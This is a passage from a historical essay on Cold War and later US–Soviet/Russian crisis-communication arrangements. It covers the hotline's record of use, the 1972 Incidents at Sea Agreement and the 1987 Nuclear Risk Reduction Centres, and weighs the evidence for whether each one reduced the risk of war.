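Smithsonian Magazine reports that Nixon used the hotline again in July 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus, and that Reagan used it several times over events in Lebanon and Poland. Jimmy Carter used it once, on 28 December 1979, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, to send Brezhnev what he called the toughest message of his presidency so far. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Soviet forces had just killed the president who had supposedly invited them. Carter said publicly that Brezhnev's claim was false, but the troops stayed in Afghanistan for nine years.

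### What the record of use shows

The public record of the hotline's use is small and probably unrepresentative. According to the Department of Defense, by 1977 presidents had released only the exchanges of 1967 and had used the line infrequently after that year. The US government has never published a full list. Much of what is known about 1971 and 1979 comes from memoirs and statements by Americans who wanted to show they had been firm. Memoirs would be less likely to include a dull message that cleared up a misunderstanding.

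With that caution, the known cases can be sorted by what the sender was trying to do.

| Message | Purpose | Effect on the other side's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson on the *Liberty*, 8 June 1967 | To explain a military move | May have prevented alarm; no proof |
| Kosygin on Syria, 10 June 1967 | To threaten | Johnson moved the fleet closer |
| Nixon on India, December 1971 | To apply pressure | Disputed |
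| Brezhnev on the ceasefire, 23 October 1973 | To complain | The more serious warning followed next day |
| Carter on Afghanistan, December 1979 | To protest | Soviet troops stayed |

Only the first of these is the kind of use the 1963 agreement was meant for. The second is the clearest case of a message changing a decision, and the change was towards confrontation. CIA analysts had foreseen some of this in 1961. They expected that leaders would bluff over a direct link in times of tension, and that one side might demand explanations the other did not want to give. They also thought Khrushchev might call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union, to make the flights more trouble than they were worth. Nothing in the public record suggests that he or his successors did.

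The CIA also expected West Germany and France to object because they would fear being bypassed. France addressed this by setting up its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain did the same in 1967. Like the United States, neither had to agree with the Soviet Union about the danger.

The hotline is sometimes given credit for the fact that the Cold War never became a nuclear war. The two powers had also avoided war from 1945 to 1963, without a hotline, so the link was clearly not necessary in those years. The period after 1963 is not much better as evidence, for a reason that simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war without the link was 1% a year, and that the link cut it in half. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance of getting from 1963 to 1991 without a war would then be

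- without the link: 0.99²⁸ ≈ 75%
- with the link: 0.995²⁸ ≈ 87%

Peace was likely with or without the hotline. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the hotline halved the risk of nuclear war and that it did nothing should, after 28 years of peace, think there is only about a 54% chance that it halved the risk. Even an agreement that halved the risk, which would be one of the most valuable ever signed, would be hard to detect from the absence of war.

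## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement: rules of conduct without agreement on blame

The effect of the 1972 naval agreement should be easier to judge than that of the hotline, because American and Soviet warships met often and sometimes collided.

For most of the two decades after 1945, these incidents took place near the Soviet coast. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began sending ships across the world's oceans, where they followed American aircraft carriers. In a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), the naval historian David Winkler describes Soviet crews aiming weapons, firing flares, shining searchlights and manoeuvring dangerously while the carriers launched aircraft or took on supplies. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy in the early 1970s, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He admitted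 that both sides took part, and he had done so himself as a destroyer captain in the Baltic in 1962.

The Soviet Union had complaints too. Admiral Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, wrote that American warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them. In June 1967 American aircraft attacking a gun battery in North Vietnam hit the Soviet freighter *Turkestan* and killed one of its crew. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the United States first blamed North Vietnamese anti-aircraft fire and later apologised.

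### Two collisions in two days

On 9 May 1967 the carrier *Hornet* was exercising in the Sea of Japan when a Soviet destroyer arrived to watch. American destroyers tried to keep it away by "shouldering", which means steering so close to an intruder that it has to turn aside. USS *Walker* took over this task the next morning. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016) reports that one observer counted 14 approaches within 100 yards in about two hours, two of them within 50 feet. Shortly after 11 the ships scraped along each other for about a minute. On the afternoon of 11 May, *Walker* collided with a second Soviet destroyer, and the collision left small holes in both ships. Neither collision seems to have injured anyone.

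*Walker*'s captain, Stephan McClaren, thought the second ship had rammed him on purpose. Within two minutes of the impact, the other captain had signalled that McClaren was in the wrong, and McClaren believed the message must have been ready beforehand. Gorshkov drew a similar conclusion about the Americans. He told the newspaper *Izvestia* that *Walker*'s crew had lowered fenders over the side before the collision, and he took this as proof of intent. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) reproduces the interview. Both men treated the other side's preparations as evidence of a plan, but a crew that merely feared a collision might have prepared in the same way.

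The two sides never agreed on what had happened. In 2005 a retired Soviet captain, Anatoly Sobolev, still maintained that *Walker* had run into his ship at about 28 knots. He also recalled that his side had wanted photographs of a new American escort, which meant coming within 200 to 300 metres of it. Streifer and Sabitov use his account to argue that American naval historians have named the wrong Soviet destroyer.

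McClaren and the Soviet captain agreed on which law applied. The Soviet captain signaled an accusation that McClaren had broken the international rules of the road, the regulations for preventing collisions at sea. McClaren replied that the Soviet ship had broken rule 21 of the same regulations by failing to hold its course and speed.

In Washington, Gerald Ford, then leader of the Republicans in the House of Representatives, suggested that American captains should have permission to use their weapons. Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, called this irresponsible and said it was not hard to imagine what might happen if warships began shooting whenever they collided. He was criticising a political opponent, but the remark is useful evidence that he recognised the danger of escalation, at least in public, five years before he signed the agreement.

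### Why Moscow changed its mind

The United States proposed talks on safety at sea in the spring of 1968. Moscow ignored the offer for more than two and a half years, even though a Soviet aircraft crashed near an American carrier that May. On the evening of 9 November 1970, a Soviet destroyer cut in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean. The carrier hit it, and two Soviet sailors died. The next day, a Soviet foreign ministry official told the American embassy that his government was ready to meet.

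Winkler, in the paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command, dismisses the connection that timing might suggest, because no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly. British behaviour also counts against the view that a shared fear has to come first. Britain signed its own naval agreement with Moscow only in 1986, 16 years after the *Ark Royal* collision, according to the list in the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

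Winkler gives more weight to a quarrel over an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia. Moscow was about to release him and may have wanted to make a friendly gesture, but Winkler thinks this explains only the date. For the decision itself he suggests several motives:

- Soviet merchant shipping had grown quickly, and Western navies could easily harass it.
- The Soviet Navy ranked low among the Soviet armed services and would gain prestige from being the only one with a direct tie to its American counterpart.
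- An agreement would oblige the US Navy to treat the Soviet Navy as an equal, which it was not.
- Neither side wanted to damage expensive ships or start a war by accident.

He also suspects that Soviet admirals worried about their own captains. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, a senior Soviet officer took aside Captain Robert Congdon, a member of the American delegation. As Congdon remembered it 20 years later, the officer said the Soviet Navy had expanded so fast that it had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties. The officer added that some of them might lack the maturity or skill to handle a ship safely, and that the Soviet Navy had invited the Americans to "implement some controls".

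In the press, Gorshkov had blamed American malice, while one of his officers privately blamed Soviet inexperience. If Congdon's memory is right, the two navies' private views of the danger were closer than their public ones. But most of Winkler's evidence about Soviet motives comes from interviews with Americans, so his list is informed speculation about a decision Soviet officials made in private.

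### An argument about distance

According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. The first session, in Moscow in October 1971, produced a provisional text.

Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a White House memo to Henry Kissinger, reported that the provisional text met all the main American objectives, partly because the Soviet side had agreed to put off what the Americans were not ready to discuss, chiefly encounters between aircraft. John Warner, who led the American delegation, expected Moscow to want something in return at the second session. Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, then ordered a study of how close American aircraft should come to Soviet aircraft and ships, and of whether the agreement should be between the two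 navies or the two governments. It was made between the governments, and Warner and Gorshkov signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Brezhnev, after a second session in Washington that month.

The hardest question was whether to set fixed distances that ships and aircraft would have to keep from each other. Moscow wanted them, and Washington refused for two reasons. The first was intelligence, which the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) had singled out for study before the talks began. American warships received visitors at hundreds of foreign port calls, while Soviet ships were much harder to get aboard, so American analysts had more to lose if both navies had to watch from further away. The second was that governments were about to renegotiate the law of the sea, and American officials feared that fixed distances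 between ships would set a dangerous precedent.

The Soviet side gave way on the promise that it could raise the issue again, according to the historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, and Soviet delegates brought it up at later reviews. American participants told Winkler that the proposal was probably harmless and probably addressed a legitimate concern. A fixed distance would have suited a navy with inexperienced captains, since a young officer can follow a number more easily than he can judge what distance is safe.

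This outcome does not quite fit the procedural view that rivals agree more easily on specifics than on generalities. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the most specific rule anyone proposed, so they settled on a general one. The two navies then needed a forum for arguing about what distance was safe, and the annual review served as one.

### What the rules require

Many of the rules cover things crews had been doing to one another. The Federation of American Scientists lists the main provisions, and Raynova (2016) quotes several in *Main elements of the relevant agreements*.

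| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cutting through a formation | Stay well clear, follow the collision rules and do not hinder the other side's formations |
| Crowded waters | Avoid manoeuvres where sea traffic is heavy |
| Close shadowing | Keep a distance that avoids collision and does not embarrass or endanger the ship under watch |
| Aiming guns and missiles | No simulated attacks |
| Searchlights and flares | Do not light up the other ship's bridge or launch objects towards it |
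| Low passes by aircraft | Approach with the greatest caution; no simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships or dropping of hazardous objects nearby |
| Unclear intentions | Use recognised international signals when manoeuvring close together |

The agreement also set up three procedures. Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Each side reports incidents through the naval attachés at the two embassies. Delegations meet once a year to review how the rules are working.

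During the agreement's first year, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the two navies also created their own system of signals so that captains with no common language could tell each other what they were about to do. A turn that looks like an attempt to ram is less alarming if the other captain has announced it.

The first annual review, in May 1973, produced a protocol in which each government promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. This partly addressed Gorshkov's complaint about the treatment of Soviet cargo vessels.

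The two governments also left much out of the agreement. The rules apply only on and over the high seas, and they do not restrict where either navy may go, how many ships it may send or how often it may follow the other. They barely cover submerged submarines, apart from requiring ships to warn others when submarines are exercising nearby. No rule covers how a submerged submarine should behave when it trails a ship or another submarine, probably because a submarine that announces itself gives up its main advantage. Both navies would have given up far more under such a rule than under a ban on searchlights, although a collision between two nuclear submarines could be worse than a scrape between destroyers.

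### Did encounters become safer?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. If incidents happened independently, chance alone would rarely make two such years differ by more than about 25, so it is unlikely to explain a drop of 60.

But incidents cluster, so a navy can change the yearly total considerably by deciding where to send its ships. In the spring of 1980 the United States sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler, in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, counts eight incidents involving the ship between 11 and 26 April, equal to a fifth of Pedrozo's lower figure for a whole year.

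The total also depends on who is counting. Streifer and Sabitov cite a 1989 study by William Arkin and Joshua Handler, who listed 1,276 naval accidents around the world between 1945 and 1988, nearly 800 of them involving American ships. Arkin and Handler warned that this did not mean the US Navy was more accident-prone, because many hundreds of Soviet accidents had stayed secret. A count based on American complaints would instead leave out most of what American captains did to Soviet ships.

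Even so, well-placed observers thought the improvement was real. The Federation of American Scientists quotes John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, who said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was building a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet one and had little reason to flatter Moscow, though he may have wanted to show that his policy was safe.

Détente probably explains some of the early fall in incidents, as does the end of the American war in Vietnam, which had brought ships of both countries into the same waters. But détente had collapsed by 1980, and if it had been the main cause, incidents should have returned to near their old level by the time Lehman spoke.

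Stricter orders are harder to separate from the agreement. Either navy could have ordered its captains to keep their distance alone, but a captain who always gave way would lose every encounter. The agreement let both navies give the order at the same time. It may also have helped Soviet admirals restrain young officers who might have taken a purely Soviet order less seriously.

The most persuasive evidence comes from particular cases. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans complained at an annual review about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Soviets also complained about how American fighters closed in on their bombers during exercises, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

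A harder test of the agreement came in the autumn of 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels trying to recover the wreckage, and the United States protested through the agreement's procedure. In Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, Admiral Sylvester Foley, the American commander in the Pacific, recalls telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and says that they did. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones also described the episode in a 1988 study. Foley's account comes from the American side, so it cannot establish why the Soviet ships stopped. But the complaint seems to have changed the Soviet navy's conduct within weeks, even though relations were terrible at the time.

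### Why officers could admit mistakes

After the *Walker* collisions, each government summoned the other's diplomats and protested, and the press in both countries reported the accusations. A captain's error had become a matter of national honour, so neither government could easily have conceded anything, whatever its admirals thought.

The 1972 procedure kept most of this from the public. The attachés passed on reports, and officers who knew how hard it is to handle a ship at close quarters reviewed them at the annual meeting. Because the two navies kept the details private, an officer could concede that a captain had misjudged a turn without embarrassing his government. Winkler found that the Soviet delegates, many of whom returned year after year, were willing to admit fault when their ships had broken the rules.

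Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, the American who led the first review, told his delegation not to posture or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might be right. He was less careful himself at the start of the visit, when the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. The delegation's leader, Admiral Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was, and Weinel replied that his people had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

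The Soviet Navy also had its own reasons to keep the meetings going. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, observed that the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet Navy valued it for setting them apart from the other services. At the 1980 review, held after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet delegates kept pointing out that it was not their navy that had invaded.

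After the *Harlan County* incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that review. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that a delay might let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. In this case, the written requirement to meet kept the two navies talking when the political mood was against it.

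The secrecy that allowed officers to admit faults also makes it difficult for outsiders to tell how often they did so or what happened to the captains.

### The Black Sea in 1988

On 12 February 1988 the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* sailed into waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. A Soviet frigate and a smaller patrol ship broadcast a warning and then struck them. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Vessels Bump US Navy Warships* reports that the damage was light and nobody was hurt.

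This time each government described the encounter according to its view of the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Issues Protest in Black Sea Encounter* reports that American officials acknowledged the ships were within 12 miles of the coast but claimed the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross territorial waters if they do nothing harmful there. The Soviet defence ministry accused the ships of entering Soviet waters and ignoring warnings, and did not mention a collision. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the same two ships had carried out a similar intelligence mission there in 1986, and Moscow had warned of "serious consequences" if it happened again. The Soviet objection had some force, because the law of the sea does not treat gathering intelligence as innocent passage.

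The 1972 agreement was of little use because its rules stopped at the edge of territorial waters, and because the Soviet captains understood what the Americans were doing and hit the American ships on purpose. Relations between the two countries were better than they had been for years, which counts against the view that good relations keep warships apart. The dispute eased in 1989, when the two governments agreed on a common interpretation of the rules of innocent passage.

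### Close passes and missed meetings

Most encounters that have alarmed the US Navy since the Cold War have involved Russian aircraft. In April 2016 two Russian attack planes made repeated low passes over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In February 2017 another flew within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots, fast enough to cover that distance in under a second.

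Moss thinks such encounters are a reason to reconsider fixed distances, at least for aircraft. American captains must defend their ships if another force shows hostile intent, and they may have only seconds to decide whether a fast, low pass is hostile. Modern sensors can also collect intelligence from further away, which weakens the original American objection. Russian officials raised the matter again in 2016 and 2017, but the US Navy remained opposed.

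Without a fixed minimum distance, the two sides have to argue about each case. In June 2019 a Russian destroyer came within 50 to 100 feet of the cruiser *Chancellorsville*, which the U.S. Navy (2019) called unsafe. In October 2021 a Russian destroyer came within about 65 yards of the destroyer *Chafee*. The U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Statement regarding USS Chafee (DDG 90)* (2021) called that encounter safe and professional and said the Russian account of it was false. A fixed distance would not have settled who was telling the truth, but it would have clarified what they were arguing about. It might also have encouraged captains to approach right up to the limit.

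The annual reviews continued through the worst years of the Cold War but have since become less regular. Moss mentions breaks of several years. The two navies met in July 2018 and July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). They did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) describes a meeting on 25 May 2021, which appears to be the latest that either side has announced.

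Russia invaded Ukraine nine months later. In February 2026, Washington and Moscow agreed to restore high-level military contacts that had stopped in late 2021 (gCaptain, *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence*, 2026). It is unclear whether the naval reviews have resumed too. Anthony, Su and Saalman expect more close tracking at sea and doubt that anyone can yet say how well the existing arrangements will work (*Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, 2023).

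### How much the two navies had in common

The *Walker* signals support Pedrozo's argument that the agreement rested on a common view of the law. Five years before the agreement, American and Soviet captains were accusing each other of breaking the same regulations. Neither side denied that the other had a right to be in the Sea of Japan, even though *Pravda* called the American exercise there a provocation. The two countries already accepted that the sea was open to both of them, and they had to agree on how to use it.

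The rules did not help where the two governments disagreed about who could be in a place, because that made it hard to agree on how to behave there. A dispute like the one in 1988 arose in November 2020, when the U.S. destroyer *John S. McCain* entered waters near Vladivostok that Russia claims and the United States regards as open. The War Zone's *U.S. Navy Denies Russian Warship Forced Its Destroyer Out* reports Moscow's account that a Russian destroyer threatened to ram it.

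The 1972 agreement therefore needed a common body of law in addition to the minimal shared premise. The two navies did not need to agree on who was dangerous, and they signed for different reasons. The agreement seems to have changed conduct mainly where admirals on both sides already wanted their captains to be more careful. In the waters Moscow claimed off Crimea, where the rules did not apply, Soviet ships deliberately struck American ones.

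## The 1987 risk-reduction centres: what was proposed, what was agreed and what lasted

On 30 September 1971, eight months before the naval agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to help each other deal with unexplained objects on missile-warning radars. An officer who finds such an object knows much less than a captain who can see the ship he thinks is about to ram him, and may have only minutes to decide what the object is.

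Their agreement came out of the same talks as the satellite upgrade to the hotline. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* reports that early discussions showed "a degree of mutual concern" about accidental war. The preamble refers to the "devastating consequences that nuclear war would have for all mankind" and the need to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These two points form the minimal shared premise, which the 1963 hotline memorandum had left unstated. A preamble is easy to sign, so the concern both delegations showed beforehand is better evidence that they shared this premise, although the account of that concern is American.

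Under the 1971 agreement, each government must

- immediately report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of nuclear war;
- immediately report unidentified objects that its missile-warning systems detect, or interference with those systems, if this could create such a risk; and
- announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country.

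The duty to report incidents depends on the sender's judgement, so a government embarrassed by an accident could persuade itself that there was no risk of war and say nothing. The rule on missile launches leaves less room for this, because whether a planned test goes towards the other country is a matter of fact.

### The crisis centre the senators wanted

In 1982 US Senators Sam Nunn, Henry Jackson and John Warner introduced a provision requiring the Pentagon to study ways of reducing the risk of nuclear confrontation, including "crisis control centers". Warner had signed the naval agreement ten years earlier as Navy Secretary.

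The Pentagon replied in April 1983 that a US–Soviet centre would be premature. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), the Pentagon worried that Soviet officials would use a centre to spy and spread false information, and that an extra layer of officials would slow decisions in an emergency. It also thought a centre would give Moscow a legitimate way to involve itself in any crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse. This last worry reflected a view of the threat in which Moscow caused many crises, and officials who held that view had little reason to invite it to help manage them.

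Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group of former officials and senior officers. *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center* recounts that one member, William Perry, had already described a pair of stations in Washington and Moscow with staff from both countries. The group recommended round-the-clock centres in both capitals, with direct links to each other and to their own political and military leaders. Each side would post liaison officers to the other's centre as a first step towards joint staffing.

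Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, credit the group with foresight because they place its report several months before the dangerous autumn of 1983. The Senate committee dates the report to 23 November, after the loss of the Korean airliner and the Able Archer exercise. Either way, the senators had begun work in 1982, so the events of 1983 did not give them the idea, though those events may have helped them win support. In April 1984 the Senate committee approved without objection a resolution supporting the centres, although the State Department still wanted to wait.

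Moscow was also cautious. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 that experts should explore the idea, and the experts first met the following May. The CIA's *US-Soviet Bilateral Exchanges Since the Geneva Summit* (1986) records that the Americans suggested various roles for the centres while the Soviet delegates preferred to listen. The Soviet side tried to link the subject to arms control, and persuaded the Americans to include the word "nuclear" in the centres' name. This was a small concession, since the Senate resolution had already used that name.

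Some American commentators later suspected the Reagan administration of narrowing the proposal to limit the influence of Congress. Gottemoeller and Zhukov reply that the Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear role, and cite CIA memos from 1986 and 1987. The 1986 memo is weak evidence for this, because it reports a dispute about the centres' name, not their role. The Pentagon had opposed an ambitious centre since 1983, so both governments probably wanted something narrower than the senators did.

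The formal negotiations took only three days, on 13 January and 3–4 May 1987. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official well known for distrusting arms control, was one of the two American negotiators listed by the Reagan Library (1987). George Shultz, the US secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed the agreement in Washington on 15 September.

Warner told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the idea began to succeed only when it became clear that the two sides would drop "their hard rhetoric" and negotiate. This supports the sceptics' claim that good relations produce such agreements. His account is more credible because he was a politician who could have claimed the credit himself.

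### What the two governments left out

The Senate resolution had listed five possible functions for the centres, in addition to the working group's plan for staffing them.

| Proposal | 1987 agreement |
|---|---|
| Liaison officers at each other's centre, then joint staffing | Each government staffs its own centre as it sees fit |
| Discuss what to do if a third party uses nuclear weapons | Left out |
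| Keep in close contact during a nuclear threat or incident caused by a third party | No crisis-management role |
| Share information on groups that might acquire nuclear weapons or materials | No duty; either side may send extra messages as a sign of goodwill |
| Exchange information on military activities that might be misunderstood in a crisis | Kept, but at first only for missile launches |
| Discuss nuclear doctrines, forces and activities | Left out; a yearly meeting covers only how the centres work |

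The functions concerning terrorists and other third parties would have required substantial agreement about who was dangerous. In the mid-1980s the United States was arming Afghan guerrillas who were fighting Soviet troops, and it classed Libya and Syria, which bought Soviet weapons, as sponsors of terrorism. To exchange useful warnings, the American and Soviet governments would have had to agree on which groups to watch, and they might have revealed their surveillance methods.

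Discussing nuclear doctrine would have reopened the dispute over whether American missile defences or Soviet land-based missiles were the greater danger. The two governments were already arguing about such questions in their arms-control talks, and did not need the same argument in an office meant to answer messages quickly.

Joint staffing failed for a different reason. It was still part of the American plan in September 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Negotiators Meet Today in Bid to Narrow Gap on Nuclear Arms Issues*. The newspaper's *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* reported that the negotiators dropped it because the centres would also contain sensitive equipment, such as military communications. Two governments could agree completely about the danger of nuclear accidents and still keep each other's officers away from such equipment. The procedural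 view therefore doesn't explain everything the negotiators left out, because some of it was left out to protect secrets.

Supporters of the original idea disagreed about how much of it had been lost in the final agreement. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) had expected most of the centres' work to be technical and to happen before a crisis began, and the centres could still do much of that. But Blechman, who had also served on the senators' working group, titled his April 1988 piece on the final agreement "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk".

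The preamble of the 1987 agreement went further than the one from 1971. It states that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin had warned Soviet readers against believing in 1965. By 1987 the two governments shared more beliefs, at least on paper, than when they set up the hotline. They still agreed only to exchange messages, which suggests that sharing more beliefs does not necessarily lead to a more ambitious measure.

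### How a notification works

The centres opened on 1 April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence. They faxed each other messages by satellite, encrypted with random data from floppy disks.

At first, the governments agreed to send only two kinds of notification: advance notice of missile launches, as the 1971 agreement required, and notice under the 1972 naval agreement of launches that might endanger ships or aircraft. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* explains that the two governments could add other kinds as they reached new agreements.

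They added one almost immediately. On 31 May 1988, in a text reprinted by Russian Life (2009), they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. For an American test, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. Defence officials draft a notification in the agreed format. It gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile's payload should come down.
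2. Staff at the centre in Washington review it and send it to Moscow in English, at least 24 hours before the launch.
3. The Moscow centre translates it and passes it to the officers responsible for missile warning.
4. When the missile takes off, those officers can compare what they see with what the notification led them to expect.

Russian notifications arrive in Washington in Russian. American watch officers translate them for the agencies that need them and deal with the most urgent first, as the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes.

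The receiver can check the notification against its own radar and satellites the next day, and need not believe that the sender is peaceful. The sender does not have to say why it is testing the missile. A notification would be little use as cover for an attack, because notice of one missile flying to a test range would not explain a hundred missiles flying elsewhere. Notifying also protects the sender, which does not want its own test to cause an alarm.

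Notices of exercises are harder to design. Under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), each side gives 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. The agreement would not have helped with Able Archer 83, because that was a staff exercise.

The centres soon became busier than planned. They were originally meant to send occasional messages clarifying a situation, according to a State Department statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Agreement Anniversary* (1997). They came to be used mainly for routine notices under treaties. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year and had handled 15,000 notifications by its tenth anniversary. By 2012 it was exchanging information with more than 55 governments, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States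 Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012).

Jody Daniel, the centre's director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov its figures for 2017 to 2022. Most of the US–Russian traffic came from New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

| Year | New START notices received | New START notices sent | Service and miscellaneous messages, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 | 10 |
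| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 | 27 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 | 13 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 | 12 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 | 2 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 | 12 |

The six-year total is 12,892 New START notices and 76 service or miscellaneous messages. Without treaties that required notices, the staff would have had very little to do except test the line.

The operators' heavy workload does not prove that nuclear war became less likely, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge. They believe the centres reduce misunderstandings, but admit there is little public evidence that the centres prevented an accidental escalation. Gottemoeller is an expert but not neutral, because she negotiated New START for the United States.

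### Two unusual messages

The best example of the centres' non-routine use comes from 11 September 2001. After the terrorist attacks that day, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, but a link from the damaged Pentagon to Russia's military was not working. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, instead sent Moscow a message through the risk-reduction centre, saying that the alert was "not directed at Russia" and was due to the emergency. Time reports that a framed copy hangs in the American centre.

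No treaty required this message. Armitage could send it because the 1987 agreement allows extra messages and officers in both capitals were already on duty and trained to use the line. It served the same purpose as Johnson's 1967 hotline message about the *Liberty*. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush that day, so he may not have needed reassurance. But sending the message took almost no effort, and the failure at the Pentagon is a good reason to have more than one link.

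Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Norwegian scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the officers on duty at the warning system. President Boris Yeltsin and his military chiefs spent several minutes considering whether Russia was under attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the duty officers if it had gone to the Russian centre in the Ministry of Defence.

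That is plausible, though nobody can know. The incident does show that a government can send a truthful warning in good time and still cause an alarm if the warning goes to the wrong office. The two countries had no disagreement about the rocket that a shared threat assessment would have resolved.

### The joint centre that never opened

False alarms also led the United States and Russia to return to the idea of a jointly staffed centre. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to set one up in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share early-warning data on missile and space launches. If one country's radar or satellites produced a false alarm, the other's data might quickly expose the mistake.

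The two governments then argued over taxes and who would be liable for damage during construction and operation. As relations worsened, neither made the project a priority, and the centre never opened.

The United States and Russia had already shown that joint staffing was possible. Over New Year 2000, Russian officers sat with American ones at an air force base in Colorado, because both governments worried that computers unable to handle the change of date might produce false missile warnings. This temporary centre fits the view that countries must share a fear before they can agree, since both sides feared the same fault and accepted something much more intrusive than a fax link. But it was also far easier to agree to than a permanent centre, because it lasted only a few weeks and used an existing American base.

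The Moscow centre required the two sides only to exchange data on launches, not to agree about who was dangerous, yet they never opened it. A government that expects only a small benefit from a project may let a dispute about liability stop it, even if the dispute seems trivial next to nuclear war.

### When the sender is accusing the receiver

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the risk-reduction link to computer security. Either government could use it to formally ask about an incident that appeared to come from the other's territory. They also agreed to exchange technical information about malicious software, and set up a separate telephone line between officials in the White House and the Kremlin.

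These arrangements were meant to reduce a real danger of misunderstanding. An attack on a power company might look like the work of the Russian state when criminals in Russia, or a third country using Russian computers, had carried it out. A quick inquiry could help both governments, provided Russia was willing to investigate and the United States was willing to believe the answer.

At the end of October 2016, about a week before the American presidential election, Washington sent Moscow a formal warning not to interfere further. The United States had already publicly accused the Russian government of directing the theft of emails from American political organisations to interfere in the election. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* says Obama used the hotline. Other accounts, citing American officials, say the message went through the 2013 cyber channel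 at the risk-reduction centres.

By either route, the message could not clear up a misunderstanding, because Washington believed that Moscow was acting on purpose and Moscow denied acting at all. If the accusation was right, Moscow could have replied honestly only by confessing. WikiLeaks went on publishing stolen emails until the election. Investigators found no evidence that hackers had changed the vote count, but nobody has shown that Russia planned to change it and that the warning prevented this.

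Sending the warning through a channel for serious incidents may have shown Moscow that Washington meant it. It also left a written record. Both are useful when making a threat, however, and an ambassador could have delivered the same text. The message was more like Kosygin's 1967 threat over Syria than a notice of a missile test.

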